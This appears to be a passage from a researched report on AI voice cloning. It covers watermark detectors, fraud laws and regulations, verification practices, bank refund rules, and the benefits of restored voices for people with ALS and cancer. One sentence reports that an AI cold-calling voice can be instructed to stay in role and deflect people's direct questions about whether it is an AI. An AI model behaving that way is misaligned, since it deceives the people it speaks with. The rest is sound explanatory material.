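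Outsiders have little basis for judging how accurate these checkers are on speech. Fletcher reports a high detection rate and few false positives, but gives no figures. OpenAI's documentation gives no error rates, and Rijo found none in the documents for Google's portal. For images, Google's researchers reported that one version of SynthID had a detection rate of 99.72 per cent with 0.1 per cent false positives, even under the worst alterations they tested. *SynthID-Image* (2025) argues that its lessons about deployment also apply to audio, but the error rates don't carry over.

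Journalists have found faults in how Google's Gemini chatbot reports SynthID results. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about one image posted by the White House. Its first answer was that Google's AI had altered the image, and a later answer was that Google's AI had not made it. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini mixed up results within the same chat, a fault Google fixed in July. Both cases involved images, and the fault may have been in the chatbot rather than the detector, so they are weak evidence about SynthID's accuracy on speech.

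### What a result proves

A positive result from OpenAI's or Google's checker means that the recording contains a recognised watermark, not that the whole recording is synthetic. If someone records a conversation with ChatGPT, for example, the watermark is in ChatGPT's half, while the person's words are real. Google's detector can help because it shows where in the recording the watermark is.

A watermark does not show that anyone committed fraud, since a disabled person's synthetic voice may contain one too. OpenAI tells users not to use a result to identify an account or individual. ElevenLabs says it can trace audio to the user who generated it, so investigators might learn more from the company than from its public checker.

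If ElevenLabs' checker finds no watermark, it falls back on a classifier that looks for traces of the company's speech models. A match from either counts as a positive, so a positive result may rest only on the classifier's statistical guess, which is weaker evidence than a watermark. ElevenLabs acknowledges that the classifier can produce false positives.

Courts may need stronger evidence than any of these tools provides. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three text watermarks, including a version of SynthID, against American standards for expert evidence and digital forensics, and found that the watermarks fell short. Their study did not cover audio, but Lee and colleagues also caution that a detection alone does not prove where speech came from.

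A watermark check can come back negative for many reasons. The speaker may be human, or the speech may come from a company the checker doesn't cover, or predate the company's use of watermarks. Heavy compression may have weakened the watermark. The speech may also come from an open-weight model, which adds a watermark only if the person running it chooses to.

A negative watermark check may only slightly reduce the chance that a recording is a clone. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a recording is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, that 20 per cent of clones come from services whose watermark the checker can read, and that the watermark survives in 90 per cent of those. The checker would detect 18 per cent of all clones. After a negative result, the chance that the recording is a clone would fall only from 50 to 45 per cent. If the checker wrongly flags one genuine recording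 in a thousand, a positive result would raise the chance to more than 99 per cent.

### Why a person on the phone can't check

The public checkers accept files, so someone who answers a call would have to record it and upload the recording while the caller waits. They would then have to repeat the check with other checkers, because none covers all the services. The result would most likely be negative, and they could conclude almost nothing from that. A voicemail is easier to check because the recipient already has a recording, but a negative result is just as uninformative.

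Even a perfect watermark would have been hard to use in the California kidnapping fraud. Deborah Del Mastro would have needed to record the few seconds of what sounded like her daughter crying, and to be suspicious enough to check the recording for a watermark.

A bank or call centre that already records its calls is better placed to use this check. OpenAI's API returns a result as soon as it has checked a file, so a business could submit short pieces of the recording during a call, within OpenAI's strict request limits. The check would catch only callers who used OpenAI's models.

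## Laws, and checks on calls and payments

Phone fraud is a crime whatever the caller's voice sounds like. Newer laws also apply to people and companies that are easier to find than a fraudster, such as a business that calls customers with an AI voice, a company that supplies the voice, or a bank that processes the payment. These laws do little against an unknown caller in another country. Checks such as ringing a relative back on their usual number work whoever is calling and however good the voice is.

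The main laws stand as follows in December 2026:

| Whom it binds | Law or rule | In force | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | US criminal fraud law | yes | prosecutors |
| People posing as a business or government agency | FTC Impersonation Rule | since 2024 | FTC |
| Callers using an AI voice in the US | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | yes; FCC confirmed it covers AI voices in 2024 | FCC, state attorneys general, people who receive the calls |
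| Companies that supply or use AI speech in the EU | AI Act, Article 50 | since August 2026 | EU and national regulators |
| People who publish a copied voice, and some toolmakers | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | since 2024 | the person whose voice it is |
| The same groups, and online platforms | NO FAKES Act | no, still a bill | the person whose voice it is |
| UK banks | reimbursement rules | since 2024 | customers who lost money |

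### Prosecuting or suing the fraudster

Prosecutors don't need a law about AI to charge someone who steals by imitating a voice. The New York case against three men accused of taking $129 million would be much the same if they had imitated the voices without AI. Reaching the suspects is harder, because the US still has to extradite all three from Europe. Arshad reports that Deborah Del Mastro, the mother in the fake kidnapping in California, doesn't expect to recover the money she wired to Mexico.

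The FTC's Impersonation Rule, finalised in 2024, lets the agency sue people who pose as businesses or government agencies. It can ask a federal court for refunds to victims and for civil penalties. The agency has since brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, according to the FTC (2026). That equals about 2 per cent of the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to imposter scams in 2025.

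The cases the FTC names involve businesses offering services such as health insurance and debt relief. In April 2026, for example, it accused the operators of Innovative Partners of posing as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. The FTC doesn't mention AI voices in any of these cases. The agency can sue a company that sells insurance because the company has a name and usually some assets, but an American court may be unable to identify an anonymous caller or reach the caller's assets.

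The rule also doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be the victim's daughter. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, but the agency's 2026 statement still describes a rule about businesses and government agencies. Scammers posing as businesses or government agencies took about $1.9 billion of the $3.5 billion. The other $1.6 billion or so includes losses to callers posing as relatives or romantic partners. Victims can report any of these scams to the FTC but can't sue under the rule themselves.

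### Calls in an AI voice

On February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone services, announced that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC (2024) said the ruling took effect immediately and would help state attorneys general pursue voice cloning scams.

The Act already restricted calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC's four-page ruling confirmed that these restrictions cover current AI voices, and did not create a new offence. The law firm Wiley sets out callers' duties in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI, Announces TCPA Restrictions Cover AI-Generated Voices*. Unless an exemption applies, callers need the recipient's consent in advance and must follow rules on identifying themselves and letting people opt out. Telemarketers need consent in writing.

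The TCPA's restrictions on artificial voices still apply if a live person controls the voice and appears to be the one speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A caller using voice conversion software therefore can't avoid the restrictions by pointing out that a human was on the line.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) explains that the requirements cover informational calls as well as marketing ones. The Act lets a recipient claim $500 for an unlawful call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. For 10,000 calls, the basic damages would come to $5 million. This is a serious threat to a telemarketing company, but recipients can sue only if they can identify the caller.

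The FCC imposed the best-known penalty for an AI voice call under a different law. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the fake Biden robocall, $6 million for using misleading caller ID. The calls went out before the February ruling. Kramer was unusually easy to pursue because he lived in the United States and publicly admitted his role.

### Disclosure and marking in the European Union

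Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for both providers and users of AI speech. Providers of AI systems designed to talk to people must make sure those people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, whether or not the system counts as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Two weeks earlier, the European Commission had published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). They call for disclosure at the first interaction, which can be a spoken statement for a voice system. Neither a vague reference to an "assistant" nor a notice in the terms and conditions is enough, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The guidelines are not binding, as Akin's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points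 out, but regulators are likely to follow them.

The duty is meant to prevent sales calls like one that a radio host in Brisbane, Australia, received. An AI voice using the name Daniel tried to discuss a property sale, and the host took several minutes to realise that it was an AI, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). Jean Burgess, a researcher at the centre, says a company can instruct such a system to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to the sale, even when someone asks it a direct question.

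Disclosure rules work best on companies that want to obey the law, because a fraudster will leave the disclosure out. If people get used to hearing legitimate automated calls begin with an announcement, some may take a missing announcement as a sign that the caller is human.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake of a real person must disclose that it is artificial. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the Commission's draft guidelines from May required this disclosure even if nobody meant to deceive.

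The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The amendment also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the other duties in Article 50 in place.

Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Goodwin notes that the EU's AI Office, not national regulators, now supervises systems built on general-purpose models. Someone who receives an unmarked voice clone can complain to a regulator, but Article 50 doesn't entitle them to compensation.

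Suppliers have already started marking their output. OpenAI extended its SynthID watermarking to supported audio on July 31, two days before Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. It cited compliance with the Act as its reason for extending watermarking to text in the EU in October, but not for audio. The marking duty also applies to open-source systems, but a person who downloads a model can turn the marking off.

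### Rights over one's own voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people control over the use of their voices, including imitations. They can sue someone who knowingly makes an unauthorised copy of their voice available to the public, or someone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce such copies.

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States, for private individuals as well as celebrities. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026. Some senators still had concerns about free speech, and the House committee had not yet taken up its version. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on June 24 as its most recent action.

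The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would do less about fraudulent phone calls than its name suggests. It would make people liable for displaying, distributing or transmitting a replica publicly, or otherwise making it available to the public. A fake advertisement on a website would qualify, but a call to one parent probably would not, because only that parent hears it. The right would also belong to the person whose voice was copied, who in the California case is the daughter, although her mother lost the money.

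The bill would make a company that supplies voice cloning liable if its product is primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The company would also have to know this or deliberately avoid finding out. A general cloning service has many lawful customers, so it would probably meet none of the three product conditions, even if its only consent check is a tick box. The bill expressly protects suppliers of such general tools when a customer publishes an unauthorised replica.

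The bill would nevertheless set a higher standard for permission than most cloning services do. A licence to replicate a living person's voice would have to be written and signed, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and last no more than ten years. A spoken consent phrase, such as the one OpenAI requires to create a voice model, apparently wouldn't meet this standard by itself.

Online platforms would have to remove an unauthorised replica after receiving a valid notice, and some would also have to remove later uploads that match it. If the person who posted the replica objected, the platform could restore it after 14 days unless the complainant sued. Takedown doesn't depend on finding the person who made the replica, so it would work even if they were abroad. Donaldson adds that the bill makes subpoenas easier to obtain, which could help identify an anonymous poster, but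 neither takedown nor a subpoena would help with a phone call that is already over.

The ELVIS Act would remain in force if Congress passed the bill, because the bill preserves claims under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025.

### Calling back, safe words and fixed rules

Someone who receives a distress call can hang up and ring the relative to check the story. The number must come from the recipient's own contacts, or from a bank card if the caller claims to be the bank, because a fraudster can supply a number that an accomplice answers. This check can still fail if the relative doesn't pick up or a criminal has taken over their phone number.

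Del Mastro called her daughter only after sending the money. The caller had tried to prevent this by asking whether anyone was with her, ordering her not to speak and telling her to leave the house at once. Fraud.org's *Generative AI is fueling sophisticated impersonation scams* recommends confirming a call by text message and asking a trusted person for a second opinion. The victim may be able to send a text without ending the call. Fraud.org offers no evidence of how often its advice works.

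A safe word is a secret that family members agree on in advance and can ask a caller for. Cloning a voice from a recording doesn't reveal it. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommended a safe word to Arshad because a familiar voice makes people drop their defences. Participants in the experiment with relatives and friends also favoured a code word.

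A safe word helps only if the victim remembers to ask for it and treats a refusal as a warning. Del Mastro had no chance to ask the crying voice anything. She could have demanded the word from the kidnapper, but he could have refused to let the daughter speak, and few parents would find it easy to hang up then. A family can prepare by agreeing to try to reach the person another way if the caller doesn't give the safe word.

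Fixed rules about requests let people refuse one without deciding who is calling or whether the caller is human. In June 2026 the FTC and other agencies ran a campaign about things that businesses and the government will never do. The FTC says that it will never demand money or tell anyone to transfer it. The ViKing experiment provides some evidence that specific rules work, since people disclosed less when their instructions named the information to protect, although they were not facing threats to their families.

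### Second approvals and payment delays

A company can require two employees to approve any large payment or any change to a supplier's bank details. A second person, who may not have heard the call, then also has to judge whether the request is genuine.

The benefit depends on how independently the second person checks. If a fraudster has, say, a 30 per cent chance of deceiving any one employee, the chance of deceiving two who check separately is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the second employee simply trusts the first, the chance of deceiving both stays at 30 per cent.

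Fraudsters already supply false confirmation, such as from the supposed lawyers in the New York case and the deepfaked colleagues on the Arup video call. The second approver should therefore contact the executive through the company's own directory instead of joining the same call. A demand for secrecy, like the one in the New York case, is a reason to insist on this check, because secrecy keeps other employees from looking at the payment.

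Delaying a payment gives the customer time to ring someone and the bank time to investigate, though it doesn't verify anything itself. If Del Mastro had been able to cancel her transfers until the next morning, she could have stopped them after speaking to her daughter. Many customers need to pay someone the same day, so banks usually delay only suspicious payments. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This helps only when the bank notices something suspicious, such as a large payment to a new recipient.

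### Caller-number authentication

A fraudster can make a call appear to come from a relative's or a bank's number, because some calling equipment lets the user enter any number. American phone companies counter this with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts the call onto the network attaches a digital signature with one of three levels:

- A: the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
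- B: the company knows the customer but not whether they may use the number.
- C: the company only knows where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may then label the call as verified, warn the recipient or block the call. The signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, so it can be lost if older equipment handles part of the route.

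The system verifies that a caller has the right to use a number, not who is speaking. A fraudster who calls from a legitimately rented number can receive an A. Authentication would not have helped Del Mastro, who answered a call from an unknown number. It is more relevant to attacks like the one in the experiment with relatives and friends, where the cloned voice appeared to come from the real person's phone.

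The levels are also only as reliable as the company that assigns them. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls an A although Kramer had no right to the number they displayed, and it later agreed to pay the FCC $1 million. Phone companies can trace a suspicious call backwards, with each company identifying the one that passed it the call. Even if regulators never identify the caller, a trace can lead them to the company that let a foreign call into the country. They can then penalise that company or order others to block its traffic.

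### Who bears the loss

American law on electronic payments generally protects people from transfers they did not authorise. It protects them much less when a fraudster persuades them to make the transfer themselves, so the victim usually bears the loss and the bank has less financial reason to prevent it.

Since October 7, 2024, rules from the United Kingdom's Payment Systems Regulator have required banks to refund most individual customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund, and the receiving bank covers half of what is paid. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules apply whether the caller used a cloned voice, an invented one or their own, so nobody has to prove that AI was involved.

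On a fraud of £20,000, each bank loses about £10,000, so the sending bank has a reason to question unusual payments and the receiving bank has a reason to find and close the accounts that criminals use to collect money. However, banks may also delay more genuine payments, and some customers may take less care.

The trade body UK Finance counted 185,733 cases of this kind of fraud in 2024, down 20 per cent from 232,429 in 2023. Total losses fell less, from £459.7 million to £450.7 million, so the average loss rose from about £1,980 to £2,430. These figures can't show what the new rules achieved, because the rules applied for only the last 12 weeks of 2024 and many banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code.

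The UK rules don't cover international payments, so a British parent who got a call like Del Mastro's and wired money to Mexico would have no right to a refund under them.

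## What disabled people gain from speech models

Speech models can hold a spoken conversation with a disabled person, understand speech that other people find hard to follow, or speak in the voice someone had before an illness. Only the last requires voice cloning. If every model spoke only in preset voices, a blind person using ChatGPT would lose very little, but someone who can no longer speak because of motor neurone disease (MND) would lose the chance to sound like themselves. MND, which Americans usually call ALS after its most common form, is a progressive illness that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

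### Conversation in a preset voice

A blind person can ask a voice assistant for something without finding a button on the screen, and a person who cannot use their hands can do so without typing. In May 2026, Apple (2026) announced detailed descriptions and navigation in everyday language for several accessibility features, including VoiceOver, which reads the screen aloud to blind users, and Voice Control, which lets people operate a device by speaking. ElevenLabs offers blind and low-vision people in the United States free use of its reading app (*Restoring voices, restoring identity*).

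Product announcements are weak evidence of benefit, because they describe what a feature is for, not how well it works for the people who need it. It is clearer that limiting a model to preset voices is compatible with helping disabled listeners. They need a voice that is easy to understand, and a preset voice recorded with an actor can provide that.

Full-duplex models may help blind users in particular, because these models can quickly say something like "let me check that" before they have an answer. A sighted person can see on the screen that an assistant is still working, but a blind person would otherwise hear only silence. This is an inference from how the models behave, not a finding from a trial.

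### Understanding atypical speech

People with dysarthria have poor control of the muscles used in speaking, which can make their speech slurred, slow or quiet. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that many people with ALS would rather speak than use a communication aid, even when others often fail to understand them, because spelling out a message takes so long. Software that recognized their speech could display their words as text or pass them to a voice assistant.

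One approach is to train a speech recogniser on one person's speech. *Project Euphonia's new step* (Cattiau, 2020) describes how Muratcan Cicek, a doctoral student with cerebral palsy, recorded 2,000 phrases for a Google research project. Google used the recordings to build a recogniser for his speech, and he shared its transcripts on video calls to give colleagues updates in team meetings.

Cicek was an intern on the project and Google published the account, so his experience may be better than most. In the ALS study, three people used Google's personalised recogniser for up to 12 months, and all three found it less accurate than they had expected. Three people are too few to estimate an error rate, but they used the software in daily life for much longer than a laboratory test would last.

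A speech recogniser needs training recordings from many people with different conditions if it is to work for speakers outside its training data. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Speech Accessibility Project* is collecting such recordings and had about 2,000 participants by the end of September 2025. At that time it was preparing to recruit adults who stammer and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing.

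The project is also a documented case of voice protections holding back work that would help disabled people. It cannot recruit anyone from Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' privacy laws. A university in Illinois therefore can't record volunteers from its own state, even though it is collecting speech to understand people, not to copy their voices.

Timing can be as much of an obstacle as pronunciation. Turn-based voice models can mistake a pause for the end of a turn, so they probably interrupt people who stammer or speak slowly more often than they interrupt others. A full-duplex model could wait through a long pause if its developers trained it to. OpenAI says GPT‑Live follows pauses, but only testing would show whether it or other current full-duplex models wait through the long pauses of a person with a severe stammer.

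### How much speech a voice bank needs

People who expect to lose their speech can prepare in two ways, which MND Australia's *Voice and message banking* explains to patients. In message banking, they record whole phrases, such as "I love you", to play back later. In voice banking, they record speech from which a company builds a synthetic voice that can read out anything they type.

Voice banking usually required people to record 600 to 3,500 sentences, which took at least six to eight hours spread over weeks or months, according to *Motor Neurone Disease*, a guide from the Walton Centre, a British hospital. Current services need far less recording, according to a comparison in the MND Association's *Voice banking services* (2025). Apple's Personal Voice, which is built into its phones and computers, originally required 150 phrases. Since the iOS 26 update it has needed only ten, according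 to the Apple feature list that 9to5Mac quotes. Apple (2025) says the software then creates the voice in less than a minute on the user's device.

Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the hospital study in the last row, *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*. They cloned the voices of cancer patients in Bengaluru, India, who were about to lose part or all of the tongue.

| Method | Speech needed | Source |
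|---|---|---|
| Older voice banking | 600–3,500 sentences, 6–8 hours or more | The Walton Centre |
| SpeakUnique | 125 sentences, or 2 minutes of existing audio | MND Association |
| Acapela | 50 phrases, 8–10 minutes | MND Association |
| Apple Personal Voice, since iOS 26 | 10 phrases | 9to5Mac |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | 10 minutes, which can be old recordings | MND Association |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | 30 seconds | MND Association |
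| Open model used in the Bengaluru hospital | 30–60 seconds recorded, 10–12 seconds used | Dange and colleagues |

Being able to copy a voice from 30 seconds of recorded speech, rather than six hours, matters most to people who tire quickly or have only days before an operation. The same technical advance lets a fraudster copy a voice from a short video clip.

Short recordings don't help everyone, because the speech still has to be good enough to copy. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient* cites a study by Repova and colleagues of 61 people about to have their larynx removed. The researchers judged 31 unsuitable because their voices were already too poor or they did not cooperate well enough. Of the other 30, 18 were willing and able to record 210 to 1,400 sentences, so fewer than a third of the original group banked a voice.

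Dange and colleagues recorded 34 patients and obtained a usable clip from 26, or 76 per cent. This rate can't be fairly compared with the larynx study's, because Dange and colleagues enrolled only people who could still speak clearly enough to hold a conversation, and tongue cancer affects the voice differently. Still, almost a quarter of the recordings were not good enough, even though the clinic used an iPhone in a quiet room and only asked patients to talk about themselves.

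### Whether the copy sounds like the person

Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director, first noticed a slur in his speech in 2008. He and his speech pathologist, Sarah El-Wahsh, tell his story in *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025). In 2024 he recorded 50 set phrases for a voice-banking program. His speech was slow and blurred by then, and the program reproduced it that way. Hearing the result made him wonder whether to continue.

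The next year El-Wahsh introduced him to ElevenLabs, which made a voice clone from a short clip of an old interview. In May 2025 he used it to give an eight-minute opening statement to a parliamentary inquiry into a land dispute. He could use long words and sentences that he would have avoided in his own speech. He noticed that the minister didn't interrupt, although people may be less likely to interrupt any recorded statement than a live speaker.

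Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS, found that traditional voice banking sounded unnatural. When he heard an ElevenLabs clone of his earlier voice in June 2024, he felt like himself again. His wife cried when she recognised the voice, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Science News podcast.

These are accounts by people for whom cloning worked, and ElevenLabs gave Barry his voice free of charge. The Bengaluru study is less selective, and its results are more mixed. At their first visit after surgery, patients listened to their clones and rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities. These averages come from the individual scores that Dange and colleagues published:

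| Quality | Patients' average rating |
|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | 4.5 |
| Authenticity and trust | 4.5 |
| Naturalness | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 3.5 |
| Willingness to use and recommend it | 3.5 |
| Emotional acceptance | 2.5 |

Patients rated their emotional acceptance of the voice at 2.5 on average, which is below the middle of the scale, though Dange and colleagues describe it as rated "more conservatively" than identity. The ratings covered whether patients felt comfortable hearing the voice or found it distressing. Only two of the 26 patients scored above 3, and 12 scored below 3. Many apparently recognised the voice as their own and were uneasy hearing it, perhaps because they had just lost that voice. Relatives or carers rated emotional acceptance about half a point higher.

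The identity score includes whether the listener would believe that a phone call in this voice came from the patient. People who knew the patients also gave it an average of about 4.5. So families most valued the quality that an impersonator would want. However, the questionnaire had not been validated, and the published score combines the phone question with two others.

The same clones had an average speaker similarity of 0.97 with one embedding model and 0.81 with another, so a similarity score means little unless the embedding model is named.

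Nobody in the study used the clone to communicate or compared it with a ready-made voice, so the study can't show that a copied voice improves a patient's life. MND Australia says the voices supplied with most devices are natural-sounding and adjustable, so people who haven't banked a voice can still speak. Cloning mainly adds the sense that the speaker is still the same person. The MND Association warns that a banked voice won't make communication faster. Barry still has to type, and in a group the subject has often changed before he can join in.

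Restoring a voice this way also doesn't require a speech-native model, because the person chooses the words and ordinary text-to-speech software reads them aloud. A model that can write its own replies and speak them in a copied voice is much more useful to an impersonator than to Barry, unless he wanted it to draft replies for his approval.

### How many people have a restored voice

ElevenLabs says it has provided more than 7,000 voice clones to people with ALS, oral cancers, Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Its goal is to provide a million, which it values at $1 billion, or $1,000 a person. The 7,000 figure is for voices provided, not regular users, and some people bank a voice in case they lose their own but never need it.

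Late referral is a bigger obstacle than technology for many patients. El-Wahsh reports that doctors often send people with motor neurone disease (MND) to a speech pathologist after their voices have already changed. These patients can then use old recordings, pay for a "voice repair" or borrow a donor's voice. SpeakUnique charges £250 for a repair and £175 for an ordinary voice, although the MND Association pays for people with the disease in the UK.

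Voices have been rebuilt from old recordings since at least 2010, when the Scottish company CereProc did this for the American film critic Roger Ebert. *Making my voice and owning its future* notes that he had hours of broadcast-quality recordings. Few people have that much, but 30 seconds of voicemail may now be enough. MND Australia cautions that results vary with the quality of the recording.

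### Brain implants that use a former voice

A brain implant can remove the need to type. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest trial, which involves a man with ALS, known as T15, who joined at 45. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software converts the signals into the sounds of English and then into the most likely words. A text-to-speech model can read the finished sentence in a copy of the voice he had before ALS.

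T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 with a trained interpreter. He kept a full-time job. By his own strict ratings, 53 per cent of sentences were right immediately, another 13 per cent were right once he corrected them, 26 per cent were mostly right and about 8 per cent were wrong.

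These gains in speed come from the implant, not the cloned voice, because a preset voice would have read the same sentences just as fast. The system has serious drawbacks. Wires pass through the skin, a carer needs about 20 minutes to set it up each day, and the equipment is too bulky to take out of the house. After T15 finishes speaking, a typical sentence takes 1.8 seconds to finalise, and one of 20 words or more takes about five seconds.

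Other implants produce sound without waiting for a complete sentence. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes an implant that converts brain activity directly into a voice, which the user hears as he tries to speak. Naddaf (2025) reports that he could stress a particular word, whereas earlier implants had produced only a monotone. In November 2026 the same University of California, Davis, group announced that a 58-year-old trained singer with ALS had sung a musical scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). The newspaper's AI-generated summary puts the delay at 10 milliseconds and says that a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94 per cent. Because it comes from a reanalysis, that figure may be higher than the share listeners would understand live.

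Ann, who lost her speech after a stroke, tested a system that works in 80-millisecond steps. ScienceAlert reports that its synthetic voice was made from earlier recordings of her. One of the researchers told Ellery, writing for the University of California, that hearing her own voice almost immediately increased Ann's sense of embodiment. The researcher was describing what Ann conveyed, and didn't separate the effect of the familiar voice from the effect of the short delay.

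Only a few people have had implants like these, and all of them are research volunteers.

### Consent from people who cannot speak

OpenAI describes no alternative to its spoken consent phrase for people who can't speak. The services that asked for a live or recorded statement when Consumer Reports tested them pose the same problem for these people.

Someone who can still speak a little may also fail the consent check. A recogniser could mistranscribe slurred speech and treat it as a departure from the script. If the phrase passed, the software would compare it with the voice sample. Barry's sample would be his healthy voice from around forty, and his consent recording would be his voice now, after many years of MND. A check designed to detect when two recordings come from different people might well reject him. No one has published such a case, so this is an inference from OpenAI's rules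 and how speaker comparison works.

OpenAI's voice-cloning service is a poor fit for patients even if they can read the phrase. It limits each organisation to 20 cloned voices, so providing 7,000 would take 350 organisations. A hospital might also insist that OpenAI retain none of its data, but customers who choose that option can't create voices. A voice made from a written description would not be the patient's own.

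Written consent removes the need for a live reading. T15 signed a consent form for the implant trial, and Dange and colleagues obtained signatures that specifically covered recording, cloning and use of the clone. A signature is easier to forge than a live reading, so a service that accepted signatures would need someone to vouch for the applicant.

Patients or their clinicians apply for a free ElevenLabs voice through a nonprofit organisation that covers their region and diagnosis, according to the company's *Expanding access*. In the UK, the MND Association gives applicants a code before they register. A speech pathologist who has met the patient could confirm whose voice is in an old recording. People with a recent diagnosis could record any consent phrase when they bank their voice, while they can still read it clearly.

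Consent is harder to establish when the patient can't communicate at all. A relative may have family videos of the patient, but could not truthfully read a consent phrase that begins "I am the owner of this voice", and the relative's voice would not match the patient's. The relative may know what the patient wanted, or may only want to hear the voice again. Barry's case was simpler because he could type his agreement and choose every word the clone spoke. Even when the patient consents to the copying of their voice, a broadcaster or another company may hold separate rights to an old interview.

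A voice clone can also remain after its owner dies. The MND Association distinguishes voice banking from making recordings as a legacy, but adds that some families find a banked voice comforting. Patients in Bengaluru could withdraw consent for future use of their voices, but Dange and colleagues identify a gap in the hospital's policy: it did not yet have formal rules on how long to store clones, who could obtain them and when to delete them.

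Barry argues that safeguards "should not obstruct the life-enhancing benefits" of the technology. He calls the dangers hypothetical, but criminals already use cloned voices. The changes above would alter what counts as proof of permission, and companies could still stop strangers from cloning a voice without it.

### Synthetic voices on the phone

Detectors pose a particular problem for people who speak through a device, because their voices really are synthetic and an alarm is correct. If a detector catches 95 per cent of synthetic speech and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human speech, a customer with an ordinary voice who rings the bank 20 times has about an 18 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, while a customer with a cloned voice would be flagged about 19 times. Improving the detector would reduce false alarms for other customers but flag this customer slightly more often.

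A watermark check would have the same effect. Published error rates don't include this harm, since every flagged synthetic clip counts as a success.

Voice authentication could reject customers whose illness has changed their speech, whether they use a voice clone or their natural voice. If they enrolled before falling ill, a good clone might pass the speaker check but fail the test for synthetic speech, while their natural voice might no longer match. These examples are inferred from how the systems work, and it is unknown how often banks turn such customers away.

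Slow replies may also cause problems before any detector does. At T15's earlier speed of 6.3 words a minute, a ten-word answer would take more than a minute and a half. An automated line that waits only a few seconds would probably hang up, and a bank employee might assume nobody was there. Callers can play a stored phrase at the start to explain that they use a communication aid. ElevenLabs voices normally need an internet connection, but users can download phrases to play without one. Acapela's voices work entirely offline.

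The bank can do more than the caller. It could record on the account that the customer uses a synthetic voice, and confirm payments in its app or by a code. The note alone must not reduce the checks, or a fraudster could avoid them by claiming to be disabled. Confirmation by app or code doesn't depend on the voice, so it works equally well for Barry and for a customer with a cold, and it also protects against a caller with a stolen voice.

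## How developers weigh access against misuse

Developers of voice-cloning models largely agree on who could benefit from them and how criminals could misuse them, but some have kept a model inside the company while others have published one that anyone can download. Access has widened since 2024, with new consent checks in some cases but not others.

### Microsoft: VALL‑E 2 and VibeVoice

Microsoft never released VALL‑E 2, its 2024 research model. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes it as purely a research project, with no plans for a product or wider public access. The page lists fooling voice identification and impersonating a specific speaker as possible misuses. It requires any use of such a model with real-world speakers to include a procedure to ensure that the speaker approves and a model that detects synthetic speech.

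Microsoft also saw benefits for disabled people. In the blog post that ruled out a release, Microsoft researcher Shujie Liu mentions generating speech for people with ALS or aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. Liu does not estimate how many people a release would help or how much fraud it would cause.

Microsoft kept VALL‑E private but published the method behind it. Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, credit the original VALL‑E with pioneering the approach used in their own voice-cloning model, which anyone can download. Withholding a model can delay others from building something similar, but it can't stop them once the research is public.

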